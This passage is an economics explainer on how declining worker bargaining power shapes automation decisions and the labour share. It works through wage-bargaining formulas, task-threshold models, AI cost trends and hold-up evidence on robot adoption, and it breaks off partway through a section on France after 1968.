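# How weaker worker bargaining power affects automation and the labour share of income

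## What bargaining power, automation and the labour share mean, and how they have changed

The labour share is the part of an economy's income, or of a firm's value added, that goes to workers as wages and benefits. It depends partly on workers' bargaining power, meaning how much of the gain from employment they can obtain when they negotiate pay. It also depends on automation, the use of machines or software for tasks that workers did before. Economists study bargaining power and automation together because wages affect whether a firm hires a person or buys a machine.

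Since the 1980s, unions have shrunk in most rich countries while robots and office software have spread, and the official measure of the labour share in the United States has dropped to its lowest level since 1947. Economists group unions with minimum wages, job protection and unemployment benefits as labour institutions, which support workers' pay or position. When these institutions weaken, workers become cheaper, so firms have less reason to replace them with machines. Automation should therefore have slowed. Either other forces outweighed this effect, or bargaining power also affects automation through something other than wages.

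### The bargained wage

Economists usually model pay as the division of a surplus. Let y be what a worker produces in an hour and b the worker's outside option, which is what he or she would get without this job, such as unemployment benefit or pay elsewhere. The difference, y − b, is what the firm and the worker gain together by not parting. Bargaining power, β, is the fraction of that surplus that the worker obtains, so the wage w is

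w = b + β(y − b)

The worker gets only the outside option when β, the worker's bargaining power, is zero, and takes everything when β is one, leaving the firm no profit on the job.

Suppose that a worker produces 35 dollars an hour and could earn 15 elsewhere, so the surplus is 20. If β is 0.5, the worker takes 10 of it and earns 25. If β then falls to 0.25, the worker takes 5 and earns 20, although neither the job nor the worker's skill has changed. The firm keeps 15 dollars an hour instead of 10, and the labour share of this one job drops from 71% (25 out of 35) to 57% (20 out of 35), without any automation. The lower wage also affects whether the firm automates. A machine that does the same work for 22 dollars an hour saves the firm money when the wage is 25, but not when it is 20. Weaker bargaining power therefore lowers the labour share by cutting pay but supports it by discouraging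 automation, at least in this simple case.

Labour institutions affect different parts of the formula. Unions raise β because they can threaten a strike, which would stop everyone's output at once. A minimum wage sets a floor under w. A floor of 22 dollars would have no effect at the old β but would raise the wage by 2 dollars at the new one. Job protection makes dismissal expensive, which weakens the firm's threat to end the job, much as a higher β would. Unemployment benefits raise b, and each extra dollar of b raises the wage by 1 − β dollars, or fifty cents when β is 0.5.

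Two workers whose wages fall to the same level can have very different amounts to lose, depending on whether β or b fell. Worker rent is the part of a wage that exceeds what the worker could earn elsewhere and does not compensate for skill or hardship. If the 15 dollars in the example are pay in a comparable job, the rent is w − b, and the fall in β cuts it from 10 dollars to 5. A fall in b from 15 to 5 dollars, with β still at 0.5, would also lower the wage to 20 dollars, but the gap between the wage and the outside option would widen to 15 dollars.

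The example also holds y fixed, but firms can raise it by investing. Suppose the firm buys equipment that raises y from 35 to 45. At a β of 0.5, the wage rises from 25 to 30, so the worker captures half of the return on an investment the firm can no longer undo. Economists call this hold-up. It gives a firm facing strong workers a reason to invest less, whereas the price of labour alone would suggest investing more.

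Researchers don't observe β directly, so they infer it, for instance from how much wages rise when a firm's profits rise, or use a stand-in such as union membership.

### Machines, inventions and the elasticity of substitution

Automation means using a machine to take over a task from a worker. A drilling robot does this, while a better drill only helps a driller bore more holes. Adoption is a firm's decision to use automation technology that already exists, as when a supermarket installs self-service tills. Automation innovation is the invention of new technology that can replace workers in some tasks, as when engineers designed the first such till. A wage cut in one country could slow adoption there and barely affect invention, because a supermarket considers its own wage bill, while an inventor has to consider the wage bills of all likely buyers, including those abroad and in future years.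 When the relative cost of inputs does influence what gets invented, for example by encouraging labour-saving inventions when labour is expensive, economists call this induced innovation.

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how strongly firms switch between workers and machines when relative prices change. It is roughly the percentage change in the ratio of the two inputs that follows a one per cent change in their relative price. If σ is near zero, firms need workers and machines in almost fixed proportions, like drivers and lorries, whereas if it is high, they can easily replace one with the other.

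Take a firm that spends 60% of its costs on labour and 40% on machines, and let the wage fall by a fifth, as from 25 to 20, while machines cost what they did:

| Elasticity of substitution | Extra labour per machine | Labour's share of costs afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | about 12% | about 57% |
| 1 | 25% | 60% |
| 1.5 | about 40% | about 63% |

In every row, the firm uses more labour relative to machines as the wage falls. When the elasticity of substitution (σ) is 1, the extra labour exactly offsets the lower wage, so labour's share of costs stays the same. At 1.5, labour's share rises. When σ is below 1, labour's share falls even though the firm becomes less machine-intensive. This resolves part of the puzzle, because the labour share can fall without more automation, but it does not explain why automation spread.

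Economists long leaned towards an elasticity of exactly one for whole economies. Karabarbounis (2023) explains in *Perspectives on the Labor Share* that their main evidence was that the labour share itself appeared constant. A constant share also fits other elasticities if technical progress works only by making labour more productive. John Maynard Keynes called this constancy "a bit of a miracle" in 1939, and Robert Solow suspected in 1958 that it was an optical illusion.

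### Measuring the labour share

The labour share is workers' compensation divided by output. In the United States, the Bureau of Labor Statistics calculates it every quarter for the nonfarm business sector, which excludes government, nonprofit institutions, households and farms and produced about 76% of gross domestic product in 2025. Compensation includes wages, benefits and employers' social contributions. It also includes chief executives' salaries, so the labour share does not measure inequality among workers.

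Self-employment is the biggest difficulty in measuring the labour share. Karabarbounis gives the example of an Uber driver, whose income pays partly for driving and partly for the use of the car. The tax authority sees only the total. If statisticians counted all such income as profit, poor countries with many small farmers and traders would seem to have very low labour shares. Gollin (2002), in *Getting Income Shares Right*, noted that a common calculation put national labour shares between about 0.05 and 0.80, and found that most of this implausibly wide range came from underestimating the labour income of the self-employed.

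The Bureau assumes that proprietors earn the same per hour for their work as employees in their sector. Giandrea and Sprague (2017), in *Estimating the U.S. labor share*, showed that for 17 quarters between 1981 and 1987 this assumption assigned proprietors more labour income than their entire income, implying that their capital income was negative. The assumption inflated the labour share in the 1980s, but by less and less afterwards. Giandrea and Sprague cite an estimate by Michael Elsby, Bart Hobijn and Ayşegül Şahin that it accounts for about a third of the measured decline. Karabarbounis prefers to assume that proprietors' income splits between labour and capital in the same proportion as everyone else's, arguing that a firm's technology does not change with its legal form.

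The other main problem is depreciation, the loss of value as buildings and machines wear out and software becomes outdated. The Bureau divides by gross output, which includes the money firms need to replace this lost value. Software and computers lose value faster than buildings, so as firms hold more of them, depreciation grows and the gross labour share falls even if owners are no better off. A net share, which subtracts depreciation from the denominator, suits questions about how much workers and owners can consume, while the gross share suits questions about production. The choice greatly affects the level of the labour share. In *Capital Is Not Taking Half of America's Income*, an analysis for the Tax Foundation, a think tank, DiSalvo and York put employees' compensation in the second quarter of 2026 at 50.4% of gross domestic income but 68.3% of income after depreciation and taxes on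 production and profits. The choice seems to matter less for the trend. Karabarbounis and Neiman (2014), in *Capital Depreciation and Labor Shares Around the World*, found that gross and net shares generally fell together in most countries over four decades.

### The record

Union density, the percentage of employees who belong to a union, is the usual rough gauge of bargaining power. *Union Members* (2026), from the Bureau of Labor Statistics, reports that US union density fell from 20.1% in 1983, when comparable figures begin, to 10.0% in 2025. (The 2025 figure covers only eleven months because a government shutdown stopped the survey in October.) Density in 2025 was 32.9% in the public sector and 5.9% in the private sector. The decline started well before 1983. Gallup polls described by The Journalist's Resource show that nearly 35% of households had a union member in the mid-1950s, though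 that figure counts households rather than employees, so it is not directly comparable with the others.

Across the OECD, a group of 38 mostly rich countries, union density fell from 30% in 1985 to 15% in 2023/24, according to the OECD's *Membership of unions and employers' organisations, and bargaining coverage*. Density understates unions' reach in countries where one agreement binds a whole industry, including non-members. Coverage, the percentage of employees whose pay and conditions are set by a collective agreement, fell less steeply, from 47% to 33.6%. Coverage is also an imperfect measure of β, because an expired agreement may still count and the union that signed an agreement may be weak.

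The American labour share peaked at 66.2% in the last quarter of 1960, according to the official series charted in Phillips (2026), *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*. Giandrea and Sprague report that the share fell slowly between 1947 and the turn of the century, by about two percentage points, and then much faster. In their figures, it went below 60% for the first time in 2005 and reached 56.0% at the end of 2011 before partly recovering. The Bureau has since revised those levels, and most quarters since 2010 now lie between 54% and 57%, so the older figures show the shape of the decline more reliably than its exact size.

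The same caution applies to the 2026 figures. The Bureau of Labor Statistics first reported a labour share of 53.7% for the first quarter and then 52.8% for the second, each the lowest on record at the time, as Crosby (2026) noted in *A new low for American workers*. A revision of the national accounts on 30 September then raised the figures for the earlier quarters. The Bureau's *Productivity and Costs* (2026), published on 5 November, puts the third quarter at 53.0%, again the lowest since the series began in 1947. This is above the 52.8% first reported for the second quarter, but the unit labour costs and prices in the November release imply revised shares of about 54.0% for the first quarter and 53.4% for the second, so the share fell from each quarter to the next. A revised third-quarter figure is due on 8 December.

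DiSalvo and York object to headlines about record lows in the labour share. On their net measure, employees' compensation was about 69% of income in the late 1940s, rose to about 75% in the 1970s and is now 68.3%. The late-1940s figure is less convincing than today's because it leaves out proprietors, many of them farmers, who then received about another 18% of net income, against 9.1% today. If proprietors' income counts as labour income, the share falls from about 87% to about 77%, whereas if it counts as capital income, the share ends about where it started. DiSalvo and York think most of it is labour income, so their own numbers fit a decline better than a return to the earlier level. Karabarbounis estimates that the American labour share fell by about 7 percentage points between the Second World War and 2022. The safest reading seems to be that the share did fall, but by less than the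 Bureau's series suggests.

Whether the labour share has fallen in other countries is more contested. Karabarbounis puts the worldwide decline at roughly 6 percentage points since 1980, with falls in most countries of Europe and Asia. But Gilbert Cette, Lorraine Koehl and Thomas Philippon find no general decline across a sample of advanced economies after correcting for self-employment, housing income and the choice of start and end dates, according to their abstract as quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The labor share is not in general falling* (2019). They treat the United States after 2000 as the exception that needs explaining.

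The timing makes it hard to argue that shrinking unions pulled the labour share down year by year. Average union density in the OECD had already fallen from 30% to 19% by 2005, and is 15% today. American unions had been in decline since the 1950s, but the American labour share did not fall steeply until after 2000. A delayed effect could explain the gap, as could a second force that arrived later, possibly automation.

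## How the wage decides which tasks go to machines

The choice between a worker and a 22-dollar machine was a single comparison, but making almost anything takes many tasks, and machines are much better at some than at others. Economists therefore model automation task by task. The firm gives each task to a worker or a machine, whichever does it more cheaply, so a change in the wage shifts only some tasks between workers and machines.

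Zeira (1998), in *Workers, Machines, and Economic Growth*, built this choice into a theory of why output per person differs so much between countries. The inventions in his model save labour but require more capital, and firms adopt them only in countries with high productivity. *Automation and Unemployment* (Nakamura and Zeira, 2018) explains that productivity affects adoption through the wage. Suppose the machine for a task needs k units of capital, and each unit costs R in interest and wear. The firm buys the machine only if Rk is no higher than w, the wage of the worker it would replace. Where wages are low, firms keep hiring people even when the machine already exists.

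Acemoglu and Restrepo (2017), in *The Race Between Man and Machine*, generalised Zeira's model. They rank tasks by how good people are at them relative to machines, so machines take over from the bottom of the ranking. They also separate the tasks that machines could do from those that firms give to them. New tasks can also appear, and these push the labour share back up because people have the advantage in them. A simpler version without new tasks is enough to work out how the wage affects which tasks on a given list go to machines.

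### The threshold task

Number the tasks from 0 to 1, starting with those that suit machines best, and let each take a worker one hour. Task i then costs w dollars by hand. Suppose that it costs 10/(1 − i) dollars by machine. Task 0 costs 10 dollars by machine, task 0.5 costs 20 and task 0.9 costs 100, and the cost rises without limit towards task 1, so some work always stays with people. The two methods cost the same at the task where

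10/(1 − i) = w, which gives i = 1 − 10/w

This is the threshold task, and machines do every task below it more cheaply than people. At a wage of 25 dollars the threshold is 0.6, so the firm automates 60% of its tasks. At 20 dollars the threshold is 0.5, so the wage cut returns the tasks between 0.5 and 0.6 to people. Machines do these tasks for between 20 and 25 dollars, and the 22-dollar machine's task is one of them.

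The threshold shows only what is profitable. If existing technology can handle tasks up to some limit T, the share of tasks that the firm automates is the lesser of the two:

I = min(T, 1 − 10/w)

If T is 0.4, the firm can automate only 40% of its tasks, although it would like to automate 60% at the higher wage and 50% at the lower one. The wage cut therefore doesn't change which tasks machines do. The firm would give work back to people only if pay fell below 16.67 dollars, the cost of doing task 0.4 by machine.

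The analysis so far assumes that the firm rents machines by the hour. A firm that already owns a robot compares the wage only with the cost of running it, because the purchase price has already been spent. A wage cut may therefore not lead the firm to replace the robot with workers until it wears out, although the cut can still stop the firm from buying another.

### From tasks to the labour share

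The labour share depends on how much the firm spends on each task. This spending depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which in the task model describes how easily the firm can do more of one task and less of another. When the price p of a task rises, the firm uses less of it, and the quantity it uses is proportional to p^(−σ). Spending is price times quantity, so it is proportional to p^(1−σ).

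When σ is 1, the exponent is zero and the firm spends the same amount on every task. Labour's share of costs then equals the share of tasks that people do, 1 − I. If cost is the only limit on automation, labour's share rises from 40% to 50% when the wage falls from 25 to 20, because people do more of the tasks. Each worker still earns a fifth less per hour.

If technology stops automation at task 0.4, people do 60% of the tasks at both wages, and with σ at 1 their share of costs stays at 60%. With σ at 0.5 it falls. Spending on each task is then proportional to the square root of its price:

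| Spending (relative units) | Wage of 25 | Wage of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Labour: 0.6 × √w | 3.000 | 2.683 |
| Machines: ∫₀^0.4 √(10/(1 − i)) di = 2√10 × (1 − √0.6) | 1.426 | 1.426 |
| Labour's share of costs | 67.8% | 65.3% |

The firm cannot easily use more of the tasks that have become cheaper, so it pays less for them, and labour's share of income falls by 2.5 percentage points even though machines replace no workers.

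When cost is what limits automation, a lower wage causes the same direct loss, but the return of tasks to people can outweigh it. With σ still at 0.5 and no technical limit, labour's share of costs is 46.2% at a wage of 25 dollars. If the wage fell to 20 dollars and every task stayed where it was, the share would fall by nearly 3 points, to 43.5%. But the firm also gives the tasks between 0.5 and 0.6 back to people, which raises the share by about 11 points, to 54.7%.

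Let ρ be the percentage by which a 1% wage rise increases machine spending relative to labour spending through the reassignment of tasks alone. A wage cut then raises labour's share of costs if σ + ρ is greater than one and lowers it if the sum is less than one. When technology limits which tasks machines do, a wage change reassigns no tasks, so ρ is zero and the effect's sign depends only on σ. When cost is the limit, ρ is positive and can lift the sum above one even if σ is below one. In the example, with σ at 0.5, the sum lies between about 2.4 and 2.7, so a wage cut raises labour's share strongly.

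The size of ρ depends on how many tasks lie close to the threshold. The example has many such tasks because the machine cost rises smoothly. If the cost instead jumped from 15 dollars to 40 at task 0.6, no task would cost between 20 and 25 dollars by machine. The wage cut would then move no tasks, and labour's share would change as it does when technology sets the limit. A technical limit can also bind at the old wage but not at the new one. With σ at 0.5 and a limit of about 0.525, the firm returns only the tasks between 0.5 and 0.525 to people, which is just enough to leave labour's share unchanged. The wage cut reduces labour's share if the limit is lower and increases it if the limit is higher.

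Theorists have made opposite assumptions about whether technology or wages limit automation. Nakamura and Zeira assume that wages are high enough for firms to use every machine that exists, so small wage changes have no effect on adoption. They call this assumption very plausible. Ray and Mookherjee (2021), in *Growth, automation, and the long-run share of labor*, assume instead that machines could already do every task and that only prices keep firms from using them. They argue that if a burger chain still employs cooks, the reason is the wage and not a fundamental obstacle to automating the work. Both assumptions simplify models of long-run growth, and neither paper tests its own. An actual economy surely contains some tasks where technology is the limit and others where wages are, so the effect of weaker bargaining power on automation should differ between industries and periods.

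*Back to the Surplus* (Jacobo, 2022) sets the elasticity of substitution, σ, at 0.6, based on two surveys of the empirical literature, and Ray and Mookherjee also think the industry evidence points to a value below one. If these estimates include the reassignment of tasks, they measure σ + ρ, and a value of 0.6 means that cheaper labour lowers the labour share even after firms have cut back on machines. But estimates from periods too short for firms to redesign production measure something closer to σ alone, and ρ could still push the sum above one. So an elasticity of 0.6 is evidence against the large gains for labour in the example, but doesn't rule them out.

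### When output sells for more than it costs

Labour's share of costs equals its share of income only when the price of output just covers the cost of workers and machines. If the price exceeds that cost by a fraction μ, the profit markup, then

labour share of income = labour's share of costs ÷ (1 + μ)

Jacobo derives this relation in a model that combines the task framework with wage bargaining and compares automation and labour institutions as explanations of American trends. A constant markup lowers every value by the same proportion but doesn't change the direction of the effect. At a markup of 25%, the rise from 40% to 50% becomes a rise from 32% to 40%.

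But a loss of bargaining power is unlikely to leave the markup constant, because it consists in the firm keeping more of the surplus. Suppose that the firm starts with no markup and doesn't lower its price after the wage cut. In the case where cost is the limit and σ is 1, the cost of a unit of output falls by 9.5%, which creates a markup of 10.5%. Labour's share of income is then 50% ÷ 1.105, or 45.2%. The same calculation for the other cases gives:

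| Limit on automation | σ | Labour share at a wage of 25 | At 20, if the price falls with cost | At 20, if the price stays the same |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | 1 | 40.0% | 50.0% | 45.2% |
| Cost | 0.5 | 46.2% | 54.7% | 48.9% |
| Technology | 1 | 60.0% | 60.0% | 52.5% |
| Technology | 0.5 | 67.8% | 65.3% | 56.3% |

When technology is the limit, profits affect the labour share more than σ does. In the last row, the labour share falls by 11.5 percentage points if the price stays the same, and 9 of those points come from the new markup. Competition determines which of the two right-hand columns is closer to the truth. If rivals face the same lower wage, they will tend to undercut a firm that keeps its old price, and customers will get the gain instead of owners.

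Jacobo's own result resembles the last row. When unemployment benefits fall and the division of tasks stays fixed, the labour share drops because the markup rises and, if σ is below one, labour's share of costs declines. Zeira's *Machines as Engines of Growth* shows that monopoly power lowers wages, which weakens the incentive to use machines and can hold back industrialisation altogether. In this model, whether a firm automates a task depends on the gap between the cost of a worker and the cost of a machine in that task, so high profits don't indicate that it will automate more.

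### Cheaper machines

The threshold depends on the ratio of machine costs to wages, so a fall in the price of machines works like a rise in pay. Replace the 10 in the example with a machine price a, so that the threshold becomes 1 − a/w:

| Machine price a | Tasks below the threshold at a wage of 25 | At a wage of 20 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60% | 50% | 10 points |
| 5 | 80% | 75% | 5 points |
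| 2 | 92% | 90% | 2 points |

As machines get cheaper, more tasks fall below the threshold and the wage cut shifts fewer of them back to people. At the old wage, halving the machine price raises the threshold from 60% to 80%, and pay would also have to halve, to 12.50 dollars, to bring it back to 60%. Computing equipment commonly halves in price, but a pay cut that large would be extraordinary. The wage cut still matters to the workers who remain, because in every row it increases the share of tasks below 1 that people do by a quarter, for example from 8% to 10% in the last row.

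Cheaper machines can also make technology, rather than cost, the limit on automation. Suppose machines can do at most 70% of the firm's tasks. At a machine price of 10, cost is the limit, and the wage cut lowers automation from 60% to 50%. At a price of 5, the firm would like to automate at least 75% of its tasks at either wage but can automate only 70%, so the wage cut doesn't change the level of automation. Further price cuts then save the firm money but replace no workers until someone invents a machine for the next task. Better technology can make cost the limit again, because it can make tasks possible to automate before they are cheap to automate.

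Ray and Mookherjee point to evidence from Loukas Karabarbounis and Brent Neiman that cheaper capital goods explain a substantial part of the worldwide decline in the labour share. If the division of tasks is fixed, this explanation requires an elasticity of substitution above one, but most estimates are lower. Cheaper machines can still reduce the labour share at a lower elasticity if firms reassign tasks to them. In the example with σ at 0.5 and a wage of 25 dollars, halving the machine price would raise labour's share of costs from 46.2% to 54.9% if every task stayed where it was. When the firm gives machines the tasks that have become cheaper to automate, the share falls to 28.8%. Ray and Mookherjee prove a general version of this result, in which the labour share declines as machines become steadily cheaper relative to labour, however inelastic substitution is within each industry.

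### What AI costs

AI fits the rental assumption better than robots do, since most firms buy it by the token, a fragment of text that the model reads or writes. But the price of tokens is only part of the cost of a finished task. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *AI and the Two Margins of Work*, restate the threshold for AI to include the time people spend reviewing and correcting its output. If this work takes a fraction v of the time the task would take by hand, AI saves the firm only (1 − v)w in wages, so using it is worthwhile only if the computing costs are lower than that.

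Review reduces automation but can make it more sensitive to pay. In the example, if checking takes a quarter of an hour per task, the threshold is 47% at a wage of 25 dollars and 33% at 20, so the wage cut returns 13 percentage points of tasks to people instead of 10. Esposito and Zhang also let the price of computing rise with demand. This would soften the effect of an economy-wide wage cut, since firms that went back to hiring people would buy less computing, which would lower its price for other firms.

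Most studies find that the price of a given level of AI performance has fallen very fast. Epoch AI, a research institute, tracked the price of the cheapest models that reached fixed scores on six benchmarks over three years. It found that prices fell by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the score. The fastest falls were recent, and Epoch AI doubted that they would last. Newer work that covers the whole market finds slower declines. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) uses data from a large marketplace for AI models and estimates a fall of about 70% a year after adjusting for quality. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) estimates a fall of about 40% a year between January 2025 and July 2026 (uncertainty range roughly 10% to 59%), and finds no fall in the last six months of that period.

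Even the slowest central estimate would be large compared with most changes in pay. If a year's progress cut the machine price in the example by 40%, from 10 dollars to 6, the threshold at a wage of 20 dollars would be 70%, up from 60% before the wage cut.

That comparison assumes that the cost of a task falls as fast as the price of a token, which is less certain. Zhu finds, as do Zhang and colleagues, that the decline comes from new, more capable models entering at similar prices, and hardly at all from price cuts on existing ones. A firm that keeps its old model therefore saves little. A firm that always buys the best model may not pay less either, because much of the recent progress on benchmarks came from using costlier models, as Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) note in *The Price of Progress*. Zhu could not establish any quality-adjusted fall in the price of a completed task,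 but the data for that test were thin, with the number of tokens per task measured only once. Zhu also cites an estimate by Emberson and Roodman that the cost of completing tasks has fallen about thirteenfold a year since 2023. The two results don't directly conflict, since Zhu's data cover only a few of the models behind that estimate.

Firms have become worried about their AI bills. *AI costs are rising for organizations, reports warn* (Capelouto, 2026) describes two consultancy reports from October in which the concern has moved from whether AI works to whether organisations can sustain the spending. Bryan Catanzaro, a vice president at the chipmaker Nvidia, said that for his team "the cost of compute is far beyond the costs of the employees" (quoted in Landymore, 2026, *Bosses Are Blowing More Money on AI Agents*). A high total bill can still go with a low cost per task, because software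 engineers now run several AI agents at once on work that nobody would have paid a person to do. The bills do suggest that cost limits how much AI some firms use, but those firms may leave the work undone rather than hire someone to do it.

Comparisons of single tasks, however, suggest that a lower wage would not make people cheaper than AI. In *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025), human workers charged an average of $24.79 per task, while AI agents built on two models that are now old cost $0.94 and $2.39. A pay cut of a fifth would lower the human price only to $19.83. Even with the more expensive agent, a person could check the agent's work for up to 90% of the time the task originally took before AI stopped saving money, or 88% after the pay cut. For tasks like these, the limit on automation is what the agents can do reliably, although the averages cover all the tasks in the study,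 including some that the agents got wrong.

Usage data from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, fit the threshold rule only loosely. The *Anthropic Economic Index report* (2025) found that businesses used Claude more for tasks that cost more to run. Computing and mathematical tasks dominated usage even though they cost over 50% more than sales tasks, and the report concludes that cost matters little compared with capability and the value of the work. But the tasks that cost most to run may also be those where an hour of human labour costs most, in which case the threshold rule predicts this pattern. The data also leave out firms that decided against using Claude because of its price.

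Cost matters much more when a firm has to develop its own system. In *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration*, Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues (2026) estimated when computer vision would pay for itself in 420 visual tasks, such as inspection. For firms acting alone, only work accounting for about 11% of the pay for such tasks was worth automating. Most of the saving came from automating part of a task, because moving from good to near-perfect accuracy costs far more than reaching good accuracy. A firm improves accuracy until the next improvement would cost more than the labour it saves, and leaves the rest of the task to people. A lower wage would make it stop earlier, so weaker bargaining power could reduce automation within a task without returning the whole task to a worker. Li and colleagues also find that far more work becomes worth automating when one supplier spreads the development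 cost over every firm with the same task. A small firm with low wages might never build such a system, but it may well rent one that a supplier built for firms with better-paid workers.

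## Why strong unions can raise spending on robots and lower other investment

So far, we have taken the wage as given when comparing it with the cost of a machine. But when workers bargain, their wage also depends on what the firm has already spent. A firm that has just built a factory loses more from a strike than one that has only drawn up plans, so its workers can demand higher pay. A firm that expects this may build a smaller factory, build one that needs fewer workers, or do both. Strong unions can therefore reduce total investment while increasing automation.

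### Bargaining after the money is spent

*Investment and Wages in the Absence of Binding Contracts* (Grout, 1984) analyses hold-up. A firm buys equipment and then bargains with a union over pay, and no earlier promise binds either side. If they fail to agree, the firm can recover only the equipment's resale value. Grout proved that if the union has any power, the firm invests less than it would under a binding contract.

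Presidente (2023), in *Institutions, Holdup, and Automation*, writes the wage that results from such a bargain as

w = β[pf(k) − rk(1 − φ)]

Here pf(k) is the revenue one worker brings in with k units of capital, r is the cost of each unit, and φ is the share of the capital the firm loses if work stops. Presidente sets the worker's outside option at zero to keep the formula simple. If the two sides don't agree, the firm recovers only rk(1 − φ) of its capital cost, so they subtract only that amount from revenue before dividing the rest.

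Suppose revenue is 100, the capital costs 40 and β is 0.5. If the firm can recover all its capital (φ = 0), the two sides divide 60, so the wage is 30 and the firm has 30 left. If the firm can recover none of it (φ = 1), they divide the full 100, so the wage is 50 and the firm has only 10 left after paying for the capital.

Now suppose that the firm could buy one more machine, which costs 10 and raises revenue by 15. With φ at 1, the worker gets 7.50 of the extra revenue. The firm keeps the other 7.50, which doesn't cover the cost, so it doesn't buy the machine, although the two sides together would gain 5. If β were 0.25, the firm would keep 11.25 and go ahead. In Presidente's model, the firm stops investing when the revenue from one more unit of capital falls to

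r[1 + βφ/(1 − β)]

This is the effective cost of capital. As a multiple of the actual cost r, it comes to:

| Share of capital lost if work stops (φ) | β = 0.25 | β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 1.17 | 1.50 |
| 1 | 1.33 | 2.00 |

When a firm can recover all its capital, workers' bargaining power affects how the firm and its workers split the money, but not how much the firm invests. The more capital the firm stands to lose, the more strongly bargaining power discourages investment.

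Workers can lose from this too. Roberts (2009), in *Is investment always lower, if it precedes the wage bargain?*, rederives Grout's result with a simple production function, so the size of the effect can be calculated. If 1% more capital raises output by a third of a per cent and the firm can recover none of its capital, a β of 0.5 cuts the capital stock to 35% of its level under a binding contract, and a β of 0.25 cuts it to 65%. Workers still earn more than under the contract if β is below about 0.56, but above that they earn less, because they get a larger share of a much smaller revenue.

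Roberts also describes an exception, in which workers can't tell which firms are productive. They may take a large plant as a sign of good pay to come, so firms overbuild to attract them. This incentive can outweigh hold-up, but only if workers' bargaining power is not too high.

### Equipment with and without workers

Hold-up can occur only when a firm needs workers to use its equipment. In Presidente's model, a firm can make a product either in an ordinary plant, where a worker operates the capital, or with robots alone. With robots, there is no worker to bargain for a share of the return, so the firm keeps all of it.

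Suppose that a robot plant would bring in the same revenue of 100 at a total cost of 75, which leaves a profit of 25. The ordinary plant compares with it as follows:

| Bargaining power and sunk share | Capital plus wage in the ordinary plant | Profit in the ordinary plant | Firm's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| β = 0.5, φ = 0 | 40 + 30 = 70 | 30 | Ordinary plant |
| β = 0.5, φ = 1 | 40 + 50 = 90 | 10 | Robots |
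| β = 0.25, φ = 1 | 40 + 25 = 65 | 35 | Ordinary plant |

A strong union and a large sunk cost together lead the firm to choose robots, even though they cost 35 more than the ordinary plant's equipment. When workers' bargaining power, β, falls to 0.25, the firm switches back to the ordinary plant, which employs people. Weaker bargaining power should therefore mean fewer robots and more of the equipment that workers operate, and both effects should be largest where sunk costs are high.

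A version of the model in which workers' savings pay for investment has an exception when workers' bargaining power (β) is very low. Wages are then so low that a further loss of bargaining power leaves less savings for any investment, so ordinary capital shrinks as well.

The sharp contrast between the two kinds of capital depends on assuming that robots need no workers. Real robot lines need technicians, who could in principle hold up a plant that is now more expensive. Presidente thinks this unlikely, because firms can reprogram robots for other jobs, sell them second-hand or rent them, and because skilled technicians clash with management less often. He makes an exception for collaborative robots, which help people with heavy or dangerous tasks. Firms facing strong unions should be reluctant to buy these, as they are with other equipment that needs workers.

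### Robots across countries and industries

Countries at similar levels of income use very different numbers of robots. Presidente reports that car makers had about 5 robots per thousand employees in Ireland, 40 in the Netherlands and roughly 100 in Belgium, France, Japan and South Korea. To test whether labour institutions explain such gaps, he studied 53 rich and developing countries, using robot data for 1993 to 2013 from the International Federation of Robotics, an industry body. He compared each country's growth in robots per worker from 1995 onward with the strength of its labour institutions in 1994, allowing for income, population, schooling, ageing and the number of robots it already had.

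Countries whose constitutions fully protected the rights to unionise, bargain and strike added about 0.5 more robots per thousand workers over 18 years than countries with no such protection. When legal protection was measured by an index of how strongly the law supports employee representation, the difference was 0.9 robots per thousand workers. Both differences are large compared with the average country's 0.45 robots per thousand workers in 2013. Union density had no clear effect in the full sample, but among OECD countries, a 25 percentage point higher density was associated with 0.3 more robots per thousand workers.

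Presidente concludes that labour institutions explain between 10% and 34% of the variation in robot adoption, depending on the measure. But these are percentages of the variation that his statistical model explains, not of all the variation. The 34% comes from a model that explains 59% of the variation among OECD countries, so institutions account for at most about a fifth of the total there. Japan doesn't fit the pattern. Its car makers have about as many robots per worker as those in France, but collective agreements cover fewer than 20% of employees in Japan and nearly all employees in France.

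Presidente compared 18 industries within 35 OECD countries, using data up to 2015, because a comparison of countries alone can't separate hold-up from the simpler explanation that strong institutions raise wages in every industry. He measured sunk costs by how little second-hand equipment each industry bought in the United States in 1994, since machines that have no use elsewhere are rarely resold. Car making and chemicals had the highest sunk costs and construction the lowest. The comparison removes the influence of anything that affects all industries in a country equally, including generally high wages, and anything that affects an industry equally in all countries.

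In industries with sunk costs one standard deviation above average, three of four measures of strong labour institutions were associated with an extra 0.2 to 0.4 new robots per thousand workers each year. The average industry installed about 0.47. Two of the three results are statistically weak, since each had roughly a one-in-ten chance, or slightly less, of arising by accident. The fourth measure, union density, had no significant effect, but it did when Presidente measured sunk costs by investment as a share of output.

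Total investment moved in the opposite direction, as the model predicts. In countries with constitutional labour rights, it was about 26% lower in the industries with high sunk costs. An index of employee representation gave almost the same result, but union density and coverage had no significant effect. Total investment includes robots, but they are only a small part of it.

Presidente also found that industries with many strikes in the early 1990s bought more robots as computer chips became cheaper. He used falling chip prices as a sign that robots were getting cheaper too. Among OECD countries, a 10% fall in chip prices went with about 60 extra robots a year, or 14% of average purchases, in an industry where unusually many workers had gone on strike. The results were similar when he used the number of strikes or the total days lost, but not when he used days lost per worker.

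Presidente warns that his evidence is not necessarily causal, because data on whole industries could hide differences between firms and can't rule out other explanations. Car making, for example, has very high sunk costs, but it also accounts for almost half of all robots in the OECD, presumably because robots are good at the work. If high wages encourage automation most where robots are most useful, car makers would respond strongly to unions even without hold-up. The fall in other investment is harder to explain this way, since high wages alone would not obviously reduce it most where sunk costs are high.

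### France after 1968

If firms respond to strong labour by changing their equipment, the response should take years, because they can't redesign existing factories. *Jobless growth* (Caballero and Hammour, 1998) traced this delay in France. A general strike in May 1968 led to large pay rises, including a 35% increase in the minimum wage. From 1975, firms needed official permission to dismiss workers for economic reasons. A socialist government elected in 1981 raised the minimum wage further and shortened the working week.

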